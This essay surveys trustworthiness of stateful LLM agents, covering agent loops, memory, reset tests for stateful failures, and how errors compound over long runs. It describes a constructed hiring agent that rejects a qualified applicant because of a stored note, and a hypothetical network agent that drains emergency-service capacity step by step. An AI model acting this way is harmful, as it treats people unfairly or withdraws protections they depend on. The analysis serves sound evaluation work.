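# Trustworthiness of LLM agents: how robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability change when a system keeps state

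## Classical trustworthiness and how LLM agents work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web browser or a file reader, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Whether to give an agent real work depends partly on how well it does the work and partly on its trustworthiness, which includes robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability. Researchers defined and tested these four properties mostly on older systems that take one input and return one output. An agent instead takes many steps and keeps records, so what it did earlier changes what it does next.

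### One input, one output

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition of machine learning, in which a program learns from experience E, on a class of tasks T, if its performance on T by some measure P improves with E. Once training ends, the developer usually freezes the result. The trained model is then a fixed function, y = f(x), which might take a loan application x and return a decision y.

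To find out how good f is, a tester collects examples with known answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from the population the model will serve, and calculates the share on which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Because the examples are independent, getting the seventh application wrong doesn't change the eighth. The tester can shuffle the examples, split them among ten machines or run them again next month and get the same score. A score on a few thousand examples can therefore be used to estimate the error rate on a million later ones, provided the later ones come from the same population.

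All four properties have formal definitions for this setting, but this section starts with plain ones. Robustness means that a system keeps performing at its usual level when circumstances change. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes roughly that wording from an international standard. As a familiar example of a robustness failure, *TrustLLM*, a 2024 study of 16 language models by Sun, Huang and colleagues, notes that emojis in the input were enough to make GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fail.

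A model preserves privacy if its outputs do not expose information about people in violation of the norms that protect them. Sun and colleagues tested models on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company, and found that some leaked private information from the emails.

Fairness means that a system does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to, although NIST warns that what is considered fair differs between cultures and applications. In one TrustLLM test, a model estimates people's salaries from their characteristics. The model fails if it gives a lower estimate when only the person's sex changes.

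Explainability means that people can get an account of how the system arrived at its output. A decision tree provides this directly, since anyone can follow the branches from root to leaf, but a large neural network does not. The standard worry is that a bank will reject a customer's application for reasons nobody can reconstruct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes a loan decision that no one can audit in its catalogue of agent failures.

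### How the four came to share a list

These properties are listed together more because of ethics documents and legislation than because of any theory that connects them. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that reduced 200 AI ethics documents to 17 principles. The five most common were explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability and accountability. In January 2021, the US Congress enacted a provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, that gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary risk framework. Congress also called for common definitions of explainability, privacy, robustness, fairness and several other "aspects of trustworthiness".

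The NIST framework that followed in 2023 lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it. NIST includes robustness here instead of listing it separately. The other six are safety, security (including recovery from attacks), accountability (which presupposes transparency), explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST is now revising the framework.

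Sun and colleagues reached a similar list from the research side. They reviewed 600 papers and identified eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They built tests for the first six, using more than 30 datasets. They discussed transparency, which includes explainability in their scheme, but did not score it, because how much is needed depends on the situation and on why a person wants the information. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) benchmarks language models on the same six dimensions, so it also leaves transparency unscored.

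It is useful to score the properties separately because one can improve while another gets worse. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Google model with versions shrunk by deleting some of its weights. One method of shrinking raised the fairness score from 44.7% to 54.5% and lowered the privacy score from 60.1% to 52.7%. Anyone who looked only at the overall average, which fell from 64.0% to 61.4%, would have missed both changes.

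Writers on agents have mostly kept the same list. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, uses six dimensions, including robustness, privacy, explainability and fairness. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, announced in February 2026, has a narrower aim. Its three pillars are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

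NIST's wording does not limit the properties to single predictions, and it defines reliability as performance without failure over a given interval of time. The tests are narrower. TrustLLM, by Sun and colleagues, consists of classification and generation tasks in which the model responds to a prompt and a script or another model scores the response. Most items stand alone, as in the classical setting. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence about the model, but it does not show what happens when the model's own earlier responses become part of the prompt.

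### The agent loop

In an agent they do. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds the text the model reads, runs the tools the model asks for, and stores whatever the agent wants to keep. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. With a memory write added, which not every agent has, one round of the loop goes like this:

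1. **Context.** The harness assembles standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note about the environment (the current folder, for instance) and the user's request. Each item has a role, and the role determines its weight: the system's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's.
2. **Model call.** The harness sends this text to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
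3. **Tool call.** The harness runs the command. The model has no means of running anything itself.
4. **Observation.** The harness appends the tool's output to the context.
5. **Memory write.** The agent may save a note for later sessions. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build on the Claude models, this is simply one more tool call: the model asks to create, edit or delete a file, and the developer's application does it.
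6. **Next step.** The harness calls the model again with the longer context, and the round repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it.

A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and people rarely watch each one. Syed and colleagues define an agentic system partly as one that acts far more often than humans oversee it.

The model at the centre of the loop remembers nothing from one call to the next. Codex sends the entire conversation again each time, and Bolin explains that OpenAI does this on purpose, partly so that customers can require the company to keep none of their data. During a run, the model is therefore still nearly the fixed function f of the classical setting, except that it samples its output, so the same input can yield different responses. In a classical test somebody else picks the input x, but in an agent's run much of the input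 at step 50 is a record of what the agent did in steps 1 to 49 and what it got back.

### The trajectory

A little notation makes this easier to handle. Let sₜ be the state at step t, aₜ the action the agent takes, and oₜ₊₁ the observation that results. One run is then the sequence

s₀, a₀, o₁, s₁, a₁, o₂, s₂, …

which is its trajectory. State means everything left by earlier steps that can affect later ones. It has three parts, so write sₜ = (cₜ, mₜ, eₜ), where c is the context, m is persistent memory (the records an agent keeps between sessions) and e is the condition of the outside systems the agent can touch.

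The model receives only the first part, the context. It samples its action from a probability distribution that depends on that context, aₜ ~ π(a | cₜ). The action then acts on m or e and produces oₜ₊₁, and the harness builds cₜ₊₁ from cₜ, aₜ and oₜ₊₁. A record in memory therefore has no effect on the model until something copies it into the context, and the outside world can change, through the agent's actions or someone else's, without the agent having any sign of it.

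Researchers define the state differently. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the partially observable Markov decision process from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on incomplete evidence about a hidden situation. Their sₜ is the condition of the environment alone, and their trajectory lists observations, actions and rewards. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the opposite practice, common since an influential 2023 design called ReAct, of treating the context as the agent's state. Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes, but the wider definition is safer for questions of trust. A false note in a memory file and an email in somebody's inbox can both let past events affect what happens later, and each of the narrower definitions omits at least one of them.

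### Where state lives

The three parts differ in how long they last and in who has power over them.

| | Context window | Persistent memory | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts | One session at most | Until someone deletes it | Independently of the agent |
| Who can read it | The model, at every step; the harness | The agent, when it retrieves a record; the developer; users, if the developer lets them | Anyone with access, including the agent through its tools |
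| Who can edit it | The harness; users, by writing messages; outsiders, when a tool fetches their text | The agent, by request; the developer | The agent through its tools; other people and programs |
| Who can erase it | The harness | The agent or the developer, though copies may survive | The system's owner, and sometimes nobody |

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, and long runs fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the full history with a shorter version. Part of that version is an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation but that the user cannot read. Anthropic instead offers developers a feature that automatically clears old tool results from the context. With either method, an agent late in a long run may be working from an edited record of its earlier steps. *Externalization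 in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when the window resets, the agent loses open plans and unfinished work unless it has stored them elsewhere.

Persistent memory exists to solve that problem. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, use the term broadly and find three forms of it in coding agents: files of rules that people write for the agent, material left over from the agent's own earlier work, and outside documentation. Which of these reaches the model depends heavily on the harness. In one experiment, they gave Anthropic's Claude Code nine rules in a file named CLAUDE.md, and it followed eight of them in all four runs. They then kept the model and rules the same but renamed the file AGENTS.md, which Claude Code does not load by default, and it no longer followed three of those eight rules in any run.

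A wrong record can also be worse than no record. On programming tasks with the software library Torch, Zhang and colleagues measured pass rates of 75.6% when agents had documentation for the right version, 71.1% when they had none, and 37.8% when they had documentation for other versions. They also object that most current memory systems keep the source files but discard what was selected from them, so a developer who investigates a failure cannot recover the information the agent had.

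In principle, the developer has full control of this kind of state. Anthropic leaves storage, access and expiry to the developer's application, and recommends a filter for sensitive data because Claude only "usually refuses" to write it down. However, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that nothing in an LLM agent stops a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it, such as a summary. They surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that more effort goes into accumulating and retrieving that state than into governing, repairing or giving it up.

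Outside systems are everything else the agent can change: files, calendars, databases, bank accounts, other people's inboxes. *Quine* (2026), a design that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, treats the file system as the only tier of state that outlives the process, and other processes share it by default. The line between outside systems and memory is blurry because a memory file is also a file. It helps to distinguish them by purpose. A memory record exists for the agent to consult later, whereas a purchase or a sent message binds other people whether or not the agent looks at it again. Ding and colleagues call these effects external commitments, and argue that each must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised it.

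### A constructed example: the hiring assistant

Suppose a company wants to fill two posts in its accounts department and expects about 150 applications over six weeks. The hiring manager sets up an agent to do the first screening. This use is realistic, and Syed and colleagues place hiring pipelines in the second-highest of their four risk tiers, where harm is significant but recoverable.

The assistant can read the folder where applications arrive, keep notes in a memory file, and send email from the recruitment address. It runs one session each morning. Strangers write the applications. Applicants also send questions, and some explain why they need a particular interview date. The manager occasionally comments on the candidates, and the assistant notes whatever seems useful.

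On the first Monday, s₀ consists of a context with the instructions and the job description, an empty memory file, a folder of eleven applications, and no sent mail. Action a₀ is a request to open the first application. Observation o₁ is the application's text, and s₁ is s₀ with that text added to the context. A few steps later, the manager remarks that the last two people hired from out of town left within a year. The assistant writes "Manager prefers local candidates" to its memory file. The session then ends, and the context, including the manager's actual words, disappears.

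In the third week, the assistant opens its memory file, as it does every morning, and then reads an application from a well-qualified woman who lives 60 kilometres away. It scores her below the cut-off and emails her a rejection. The three kinds of state now differ in how long they last and who can change them. That morning's context holds the application and the score, and will be gone by the afternoon. The memory file holds one line about local candidates, which the manager could delete if she knew it was there. The rejection is in the applicant's inbox, where neither the assistant nor the manager can reach it.

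## What makes a failure stateful, and why state might make trust harder

The obvious explanation for the hiring assistant's rejection is the line about local candidates in its memory file, but the assistant might instead have misread the applicant's CV, or the job description alone might have led it to the same decision. To find out, the company could delete that line from a copy of the assistant's memory file and rerun the same application in a sandbox, where nothing the assistant sends reaches anyone.

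### The reset test

A failure is stateful if it disappears when the earlier state is replaced with a clean one and the current input stays the same. If the failure persists, the cause lies in the model, the instructions or the application.

A language model samples its output, so the test has to compare rates. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent fails on a given input when it starts from state s, and let s* be the clean state. The effect of the state is

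Δ = p(s) − p(s*).

Suppose the assistant rejects the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it. Then Δ is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The note accounts for most of the rejections, although we can't tell which of the 18 would have happened without it.

Most published explanations of agent failures rest on weaker evidence, because a person or model only reads the finished transcript and names a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want researchers to pause a run partway, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. Researchers could correct earlier errors (the reset test), replace the history with harmless text of the same length, attribute the same words to a different speaker, or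 plant an error where there was none.

A tester can easily swap the context by submitting a corrected conversation, because Anthropic lets developers include earlier assistant messages that Claude never wrote. Restoring files and databases takes more care. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states from a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then ran a fixed script from each restored copy, with no language model involved. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Once the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original. The final grades were the same throughout, so a tester who checked only grades would have missed the problem.

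A "clean" state can usefully be defined as the state the agent would have had if the suspect event had gone properly. This has to include the outside world as well as the agent's record of it. An empty context would not qualify, because it would lack the task.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They left the wrong value in the grid but edited the record to show that the agent had entered the right one. Models that continued these runs got 44% of the next few targets right, compared with 50% when the record was unedited. A tester who cleaned only the transcript would have concluded that the earlier mistake did no harm. Editing the record alone measures only the effect of what the agent reads. Measuring the full effect of the mistake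 requires repairing both the record and the environment, or restarting from before the mistake.

### Other explanations to rule out

Chance is the most common rival explanation. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, copied coding agents' runs at a chosen step and let the same model continue at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. One model's continuations departed from the original run in about half the copies, and another's in more than 90%. A single clean rerun that succeeds is therefore weak evidence that state caused the failure. The tester also needs repeated runs from the unclean state.

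Models also get worse as their context grows, whatever it contains. To separate this from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a very simple task in which they looked up numbers in a supplied dictionary and kept a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that every answer was correct, so any remaining loss of accuracy at turn 100 was due to length. They then planted errors in the history, and accuracy fell further, an extra loss they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 on a corrected history, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

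The clean history should be as long as the real one, because resetting to a short context would fix both problems without showing which one caused the failure. Even irrelevant text can harm some parts of a task more than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks of text harmed the model's ability to carry a counter from step to step far more than its work on the current item.

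Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ from the inputs in the tests. If the company tested the assistant on typed CVs and the assistant misreads a scanned one, it will also misread that CV with an empty memory file, so the failure isn't stateful.

The reset also does not undo retraining. If the company fine-tuned the model on the assistant's past rejections, the bias would stay in the weights even after the company wiped the context, the memory file and the mailbox.

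### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent answers staff questions from a company handbook it cannot edit, and the handbook gives the wrong holiday allowance. The agent did not introduce the error, so restoring the state from before the run does not remove it, and the agent fails again. Over the whole run, the failure comes from a bad input rather than from state. But if the agent read the handbook at step 3 and miscalculates someone's leave at step 40, the wrong figure is already in its context, and correcting the context at step 40 makes the failure disappear. Whether the failure counts as stateful therefore depends on the point from which the tester resets, so a report of a stateful failure should state that point.

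Even an agent with no memory can carry errors forward through the files it edits. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 304 real software bugs, arranged in 100 chains in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, the success rate was 58.9% when the agent was given a repository containing the correct fixes for all earlier bugs. It fell to 36.5% when the agent inherited its own fixes but began each bug with a fresh conversation. Keeping the conversation as well made almost no difference (36.9%), which suggests that the drop came from the files alone.

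The later bugs were not harder in themselves. With correct earlier fixes, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. When it had to build on its own earlier fixes, it solved 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%.

Jin and colleagues then applied a reset to individual failures, using runs that kept the full conversation history within each bug. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 (48%) became successes when the repository was correct. Some of these changes may be luck, since an agent can pass in one run and fail in the next. Others may reflect unfair tests, because a later test sometimes relies on a requirement the earlier bug report never mentioned. But neither is likely to explain a drop that appeared in all 21 combinations of model and context method. When they could trace a failure to a specific file, the usual cause was that the agent had earlier changed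 too little rather than too much.

In the last case, the memory is correct but used in the wrong setting. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons about past failures mislead an agent when they stay in its context and the failure in question isn't present. Removing the lessons improved performance. The errors these lessons cause are stateful by the reset test, even though nothing in the state is false. A note that candidates need a driving licence could be right for last year's sales vacancy and harmful in a search for accountants. Correcting the note wouldn't help, so the harness has to control when the agent sees it. *Sentry* does this by retrieving a lesson only after detecting a matching failure.

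### Why state might make trust harder

The argument that state makes trust harder has four premises:

1. What people need to judge is the whole trajectory.
2. Good steps do not guarantee a good trajectory.
3. State carries deviations forward.
4. Nobody can undo some of the effects on outside systems.

The conclusion is that tests on single outputs do not establish that an agent is trustworthy. Each of the four premises is true of some agents and tasks, but the objections limit how widely each one applies.

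Some rules apply only to sequences of actions, so checking them means judging the agent's whole trajectory. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with no attacker, in which an agent allocates capacity on a 5G network and takes a little from the emergency services at each step. Each reallocation passes its own check, but the emergency services do not get their capacity back within the time the rules require.

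Testing only the final output is enough when that output contains everything people care about. For an agent that answers unrelated factual questions and changes nothing, judging the trajectory adds little to judging each answer. In ChainSWE, however, a fix can pass its own tests and still leave the repository unfit for the next fix, so testing the output alone is not enough.

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to a harmful run. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a minimal version of this premise for agents that combine their capabilities. Suppose a leak requires both access to applicants' medical notes and the ability to email outsiders. An agent with only one of these capabilities cannot leak the notes, but two agents with one each can do it together. The same reasoning applies to two permitted steps in one run. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026)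 notes that software engineers have studied clashes between individually sound components since at least the 1990s.

A check on each step can still guarantee a good trajectory in many cases. The check must be able to read the relevant state, and someone must have written the rule down precisely. If the rule holds in the starting state and every step the agent is allowed to take preserves it, then by induction it holds at every later state. For example, a program can enforce "The assistant emails only people who have applied" by checking each email. Even the 5G rule becomes checkable if the harness records how long the emergency services have been short of capacity and consults that record before each reallocation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems, AgentVerify and AgentProof, that verify properties such as memory integrity and correct tool use separately and then combine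 them. Qualities such as maintainable code are much harder to guarantee this way.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) offers some evidence that code quality declines when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Across 15 coding agents, the code became more tangled in 77% of trajectories. Telling the agents to write good code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline. However, the best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, so most of these trajectories also contained many bad steps.

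ChainSWE is good evidence that deviations can persist. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can return after it is deleted, even though the model's weights stay fixed. An agent stores a faulty rule and acts on it, so the record of that run contains the faulty behaviour. When the agent later draws lessons from its records, it writes the rule again, even if somebody has deleted the original. The paper's evidence for this cycle is an association between older and newer rules, which is weaker than a reset test.

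The comparison of memory designs is more direct, but its results are mixed. With the model Llama-4-Scout, a plain agent solved 9.4% of new tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. An agent that stored its past runs solved 20.0%, but one that also stored rules drawn from those runs solved only 7.2%, worse than the plain agent. With Gemma-4, the same combination solved 56.3%, the best result of any design on that benchmark.

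Sinha and colleagues also found an exception in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, which did not self-condition even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that training for task success makes these models less inclined to continue a pattern of errors, or that the models approach each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Reasoning did not solve the problem for the agents in ChainSWE, where Jin and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort. This is probably because the model in the running-total task had exact instructions at each turn, whereas a coding agent first has to notice that a file is wrong. Persistence therefore needs to be measured for each model and kind of state.

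**An agent's effects can last.** Syed and colleagues contrast a chatbot's false statement, which someone can usually check and correct, with an action in a bank account or a clinic, which may be hard to reverse. But this difference comes from permission to act, not from state. A classical model that rejects loans automatically can do lasting harm with a single output. When actions are hard to reverse, people should demand stronger evidence before they deploy an agent. That evidence is hard to get because of the other three premises.

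### The full-history objection

A sceptic can object that none of this is new in principle, because any system with state is also a stateless function of its whole history. Mostafavi writes an agent's action as

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ),

where H is the history, o is the latest observation and θ stands for the model's weights. If the history counts as part of the input, the classical picture returns: one input, one output and a fixed function. This is also how Codex and, by default, Anthropic's main programming interface work. A tester could then collect a sample of histories and score the agent's next action on each, just as before.

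The objection is formally correct, but the sample is hard to get because an agent writes much of its own history. A loan applicant's income does not depend on which model the bank uses. If the developer changes an agent's model, however, the histories change too, and logs from the old model no longer represent the inputs the new one will receive.

Gonuguntla measured this problem by switching models partway through coding runs. After an early switch, the next action differed from the log in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. On average, the new model matched only 3–8% of the logged steps before the two runs diverged. An evaluator that relied on logs was also wrong in all five cases where either it or the live run reported a success. That sample is very small because these small models almost never solved a task, but the finding that actions diverge is based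 on about 900 runs.

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by acting and receiving rewards, has dealt with this mismatch for decades under the name off-policy evaluation. The standard correction gives each logged run a weight:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | Hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | Hₜ),

that is, how much likelier the new system is than the old one to take each logged action, multiplied over all the steps. This works for short runs with few possible actions. Over 50 steps, a ratio of 1.2 at each step gives a weight of about 9,100, while a ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.00001, so a handful of logs dominate the estimate. As Gonuguntla notes, the actions here are also free text, and the old model would almost never have produced most of what the new one writes.

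A tester cannot check every possible history, because a 50-step run would have 10⁵⁰ of them if each step could turn out in just ten ways.

The sceptic can still reasonably reply that a tester could run the new agent live and count whole runs. If every run starts from the same state in its own sandbox, the runs are independent and classical statistics apply. With no failures in n runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs would support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. That would cost around $20,000 at the prices Jin and colleagues paid, which were at most about $7 for a chain of bugs.

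This takes far more work when the system has persistent memory. The hiring assistant's Tuesday session depends on what it wrote on Monday, so only whole six-week searches can be treated as independent. The tester would need to simulate 3,000 of them, each with its own applicants and talkative manager.

Feedback of this kind was already familiar from recommender systems, which influence the clicks they later learn from, and from lending and policing models, whose decisions shape the data about groups of people. Existing tools are harder to apply to agents, because agents' actions are open-ended text and their state is spread across files, notes and other people's systems.

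### How state can help

State also gives people something to inspect and correct. The hiring manager can find and delete a stored line about preferring local candidates, but could not do so if the preference were in the model's weights. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, Alglave (2026) argues that well-designed agent systems may be more trustworthy than a bare language model because they have explicit interfaces between their parts. A developer can limit what the agent sees before it retrieves anything, attach sources to information as it moves through the system, restrict what the agent may delegate, and run checks before an action takes effect. Lotfi and colleagues add that an agent can produce a structured record of its actions, which might make it easier to audit than the human process it replaces.

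These are arguments about what designers could build. Alglave concedes that even tightly bounded agents are hard to control today, because language models can disregard their instructions. But the experiments show that changing the state can improve an agent without retraining. In the planning-grid study, Pakhomov and colleagues also tried leaving the error in the record and adding a truthful note that identified and corrected it. The models then got 66% of the next targets right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. Most of the gain came from the one entry the note named, and the note's writer had to know the right answer.

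Memory can also make an agent better at its work. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Wang and colleagues raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70.4% to 84.4% by letting it consult its past runs. The rate reached 96.0% when the agent also drew fresh guidance from those runs as needed and discarded it after each task. Discarding the guidance prevents a bad rule from remaining in memory, although the rule's influence can still survive in the stored runs.

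Fully correcting state means finding everything that depends on it. The manager can delete the line about local candidates in seconds, but the assistant may already have used it to score other applicants, and those scores are still in its files. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tests a repair method that traces which later conclusions relied on a faulty memory and replays only the affected work. Its replay ratio was 12.3%, and replaying without that selection raised the ratio to 75.5% without recovering more cases. Another method, with a replay ratio of 9.1%, recovered only 60.7% of cases because it left some effects of the faulty memory in place.

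## How errors compound over many steps

An agent applying for jobs can take hundreds of steps in a morning, so even a small error rate per step adds up. How fast depends on whether the agent can repair its errors and whether one error makes the next more likely, though the simplest calculation leaves out both factors.

### The basic formula

Let p be the chance that an agent gets any one step right. If the steps are independent, it gets two in a row right with probability p × p, and all T steps right with probability pᵀ. To find the longest task it can finish with probability s, set pᵀ = s and take logarithms. This gives T ln p = ln s, so the agent's horizon is

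H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why progress can appear to be slowing on short-task benchmarks when it isn't. To double an agent's horizon, a developer has to halve its error rate, and each halving adds less to the single-step score than the one before.

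The last column shows that an agent that completes 693-step tasks half the time can manage only about 10 steps if its user needs 99% success. Small differences in accuracy also grow with the number of steps. After 69 steps, 99% accuracy per step leaves a 50% chance of success, while 98% leaves 25%. A slight gap in accuracy between two groups of applicants could widen in the same way.

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success, and that the agent never recovers from an error. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If both hold, long enough runs will almost always fail, because pᵀ approaches zero as T grows for any p below 1. Real runs break both assumptions, and tools that fail partway add further errors.

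### Agents that repair their errors

Suppose the hiring assistant keeps a list of the applications it has scored. At each step it has a 1% chance of corrupting a correct list. If the list is already wrong, it has a 20% chance of noticing and fixing it. Let qₜ be the chance that the list is correct after t steps. Then

qₜ₊₁ = 0.99qₜ + 0.2(1 − qₜ).

Over a long run, q settles at 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.2), or about 95%, the value that this equation leaves unchanged. On average, the list stays correct for 100 steps and then wrong for 5, so it is correct for 100 of every 105 steps. After 500 steps, the chance that the list is correct is still about 95%, compared with 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, without repair.

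The long-run figure depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the error rate. Doubling the repair rate or halving the error rate therefore has the same effect, raising the figure from 95.2% to 97.6%. Better checking can thus help as much as a better model.

But the agent can only repair errors it can undo. If one error in twenty is permanent, such as a rejection sent to the wrong applicant, half of all runs will contain a permanent error after about 1,450 steps. That is far more than 69 steps, but the chance of a clean run still falls towards zero. A wrong list can also do lasting harm if the assistant sends its emails during the five steps before it fixes the list.

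### When one error leads to another

When steps depend on each other, errors can compound much faster than the basic formula suggests. Researchers met this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who rarely leaves the lane. The recordings then contain few examples of how to get back into it. Once the program drifts towards the verge, it is in a situation its training barely covered and may keep making mistakes.

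In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much worse a program can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the program errs with probability ε, on average, in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, the program's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

The square appears because an early error can spoil every step after it. If the chance of a first error at step t is about ε, and the program then gets everything wrong until the end, that error costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all possible values of t gives

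ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. The total can reach the full εT² if the errors cluster at the start of the task, where each one spoils the most steps.

This quadratic growth is a worst case, and a different way of training can avoid it. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the program act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and training it again on the answers. If the expert can recover easily from those situations, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T². The quadratic growth therefore comes from learning only from good runs, not from acting in sequence itself.

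The bound applies to the number of wrong steps, whereas pᵀ is the probability that a run has no errors. If a single error ruins a task, what happens afterwards doesn't affect the success rate. Errors that cause further errors matter when the agent could otherwise have recovered, or when ten mistakes do more harm than one.

### Testing for self-conditioning

Language models face a similar risk, because their own mistakes can fill their context over a long run. In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model both the plan and the facts, so any failure was one of execution. In the simplest version, the model added only one number to the total each turn.

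The researchers score a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Otherwise a single mistake would make every later answer count as an error, and accuracy would appear to fall even if the model made no more mistakes.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models were not allowed to reason before answering, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so a constant per-turn accuracy could not describe the results.

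The experiments with edited histories described earlier showed that part of this fall came from the length of the context and part from self-conditioning. Larger models completed many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. Taking the majority of several answers from a model did not reproduce that benefit. But increasing model size removed only the loss due to length. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning arises because models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one. A larger model may be better at continuing that pattern.

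The exceptions were the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, whose written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and asking it to check its own answers helped only partly. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced it, which is an option for tasks that don't need the full record.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while the largest models without reasoning managed no more than six. These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced all of those tested, but the method of editing histories still applies to any model.

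### Carrying a number for 400 steps

An October 2026 follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked separate abilities over 400 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger one record at a time. For each record, it wrote how many records it had seen, added two numbers, and reported whether the record's code had appeared before.

Without irrelevant text in its input, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When the experimenter inserted a block of such text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In one set of 20 runs, 5,072 of the 8,000 answers contained a wrong count, although the additions were no less accurate than before.

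In a further test, the experimenter introduced an error partway through each run by changing the count in one of the model's past answers to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. In the repair calculation above, the repair rate was therefore zero without outside information and at least one half with it.

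Ordinary software can count records, so a harness could supply this reminder with little computation. But the reminder has to be specific. In every run that repeated the task's rules before each record, the agent made mistakes in spotting duplicates within 25 steps.

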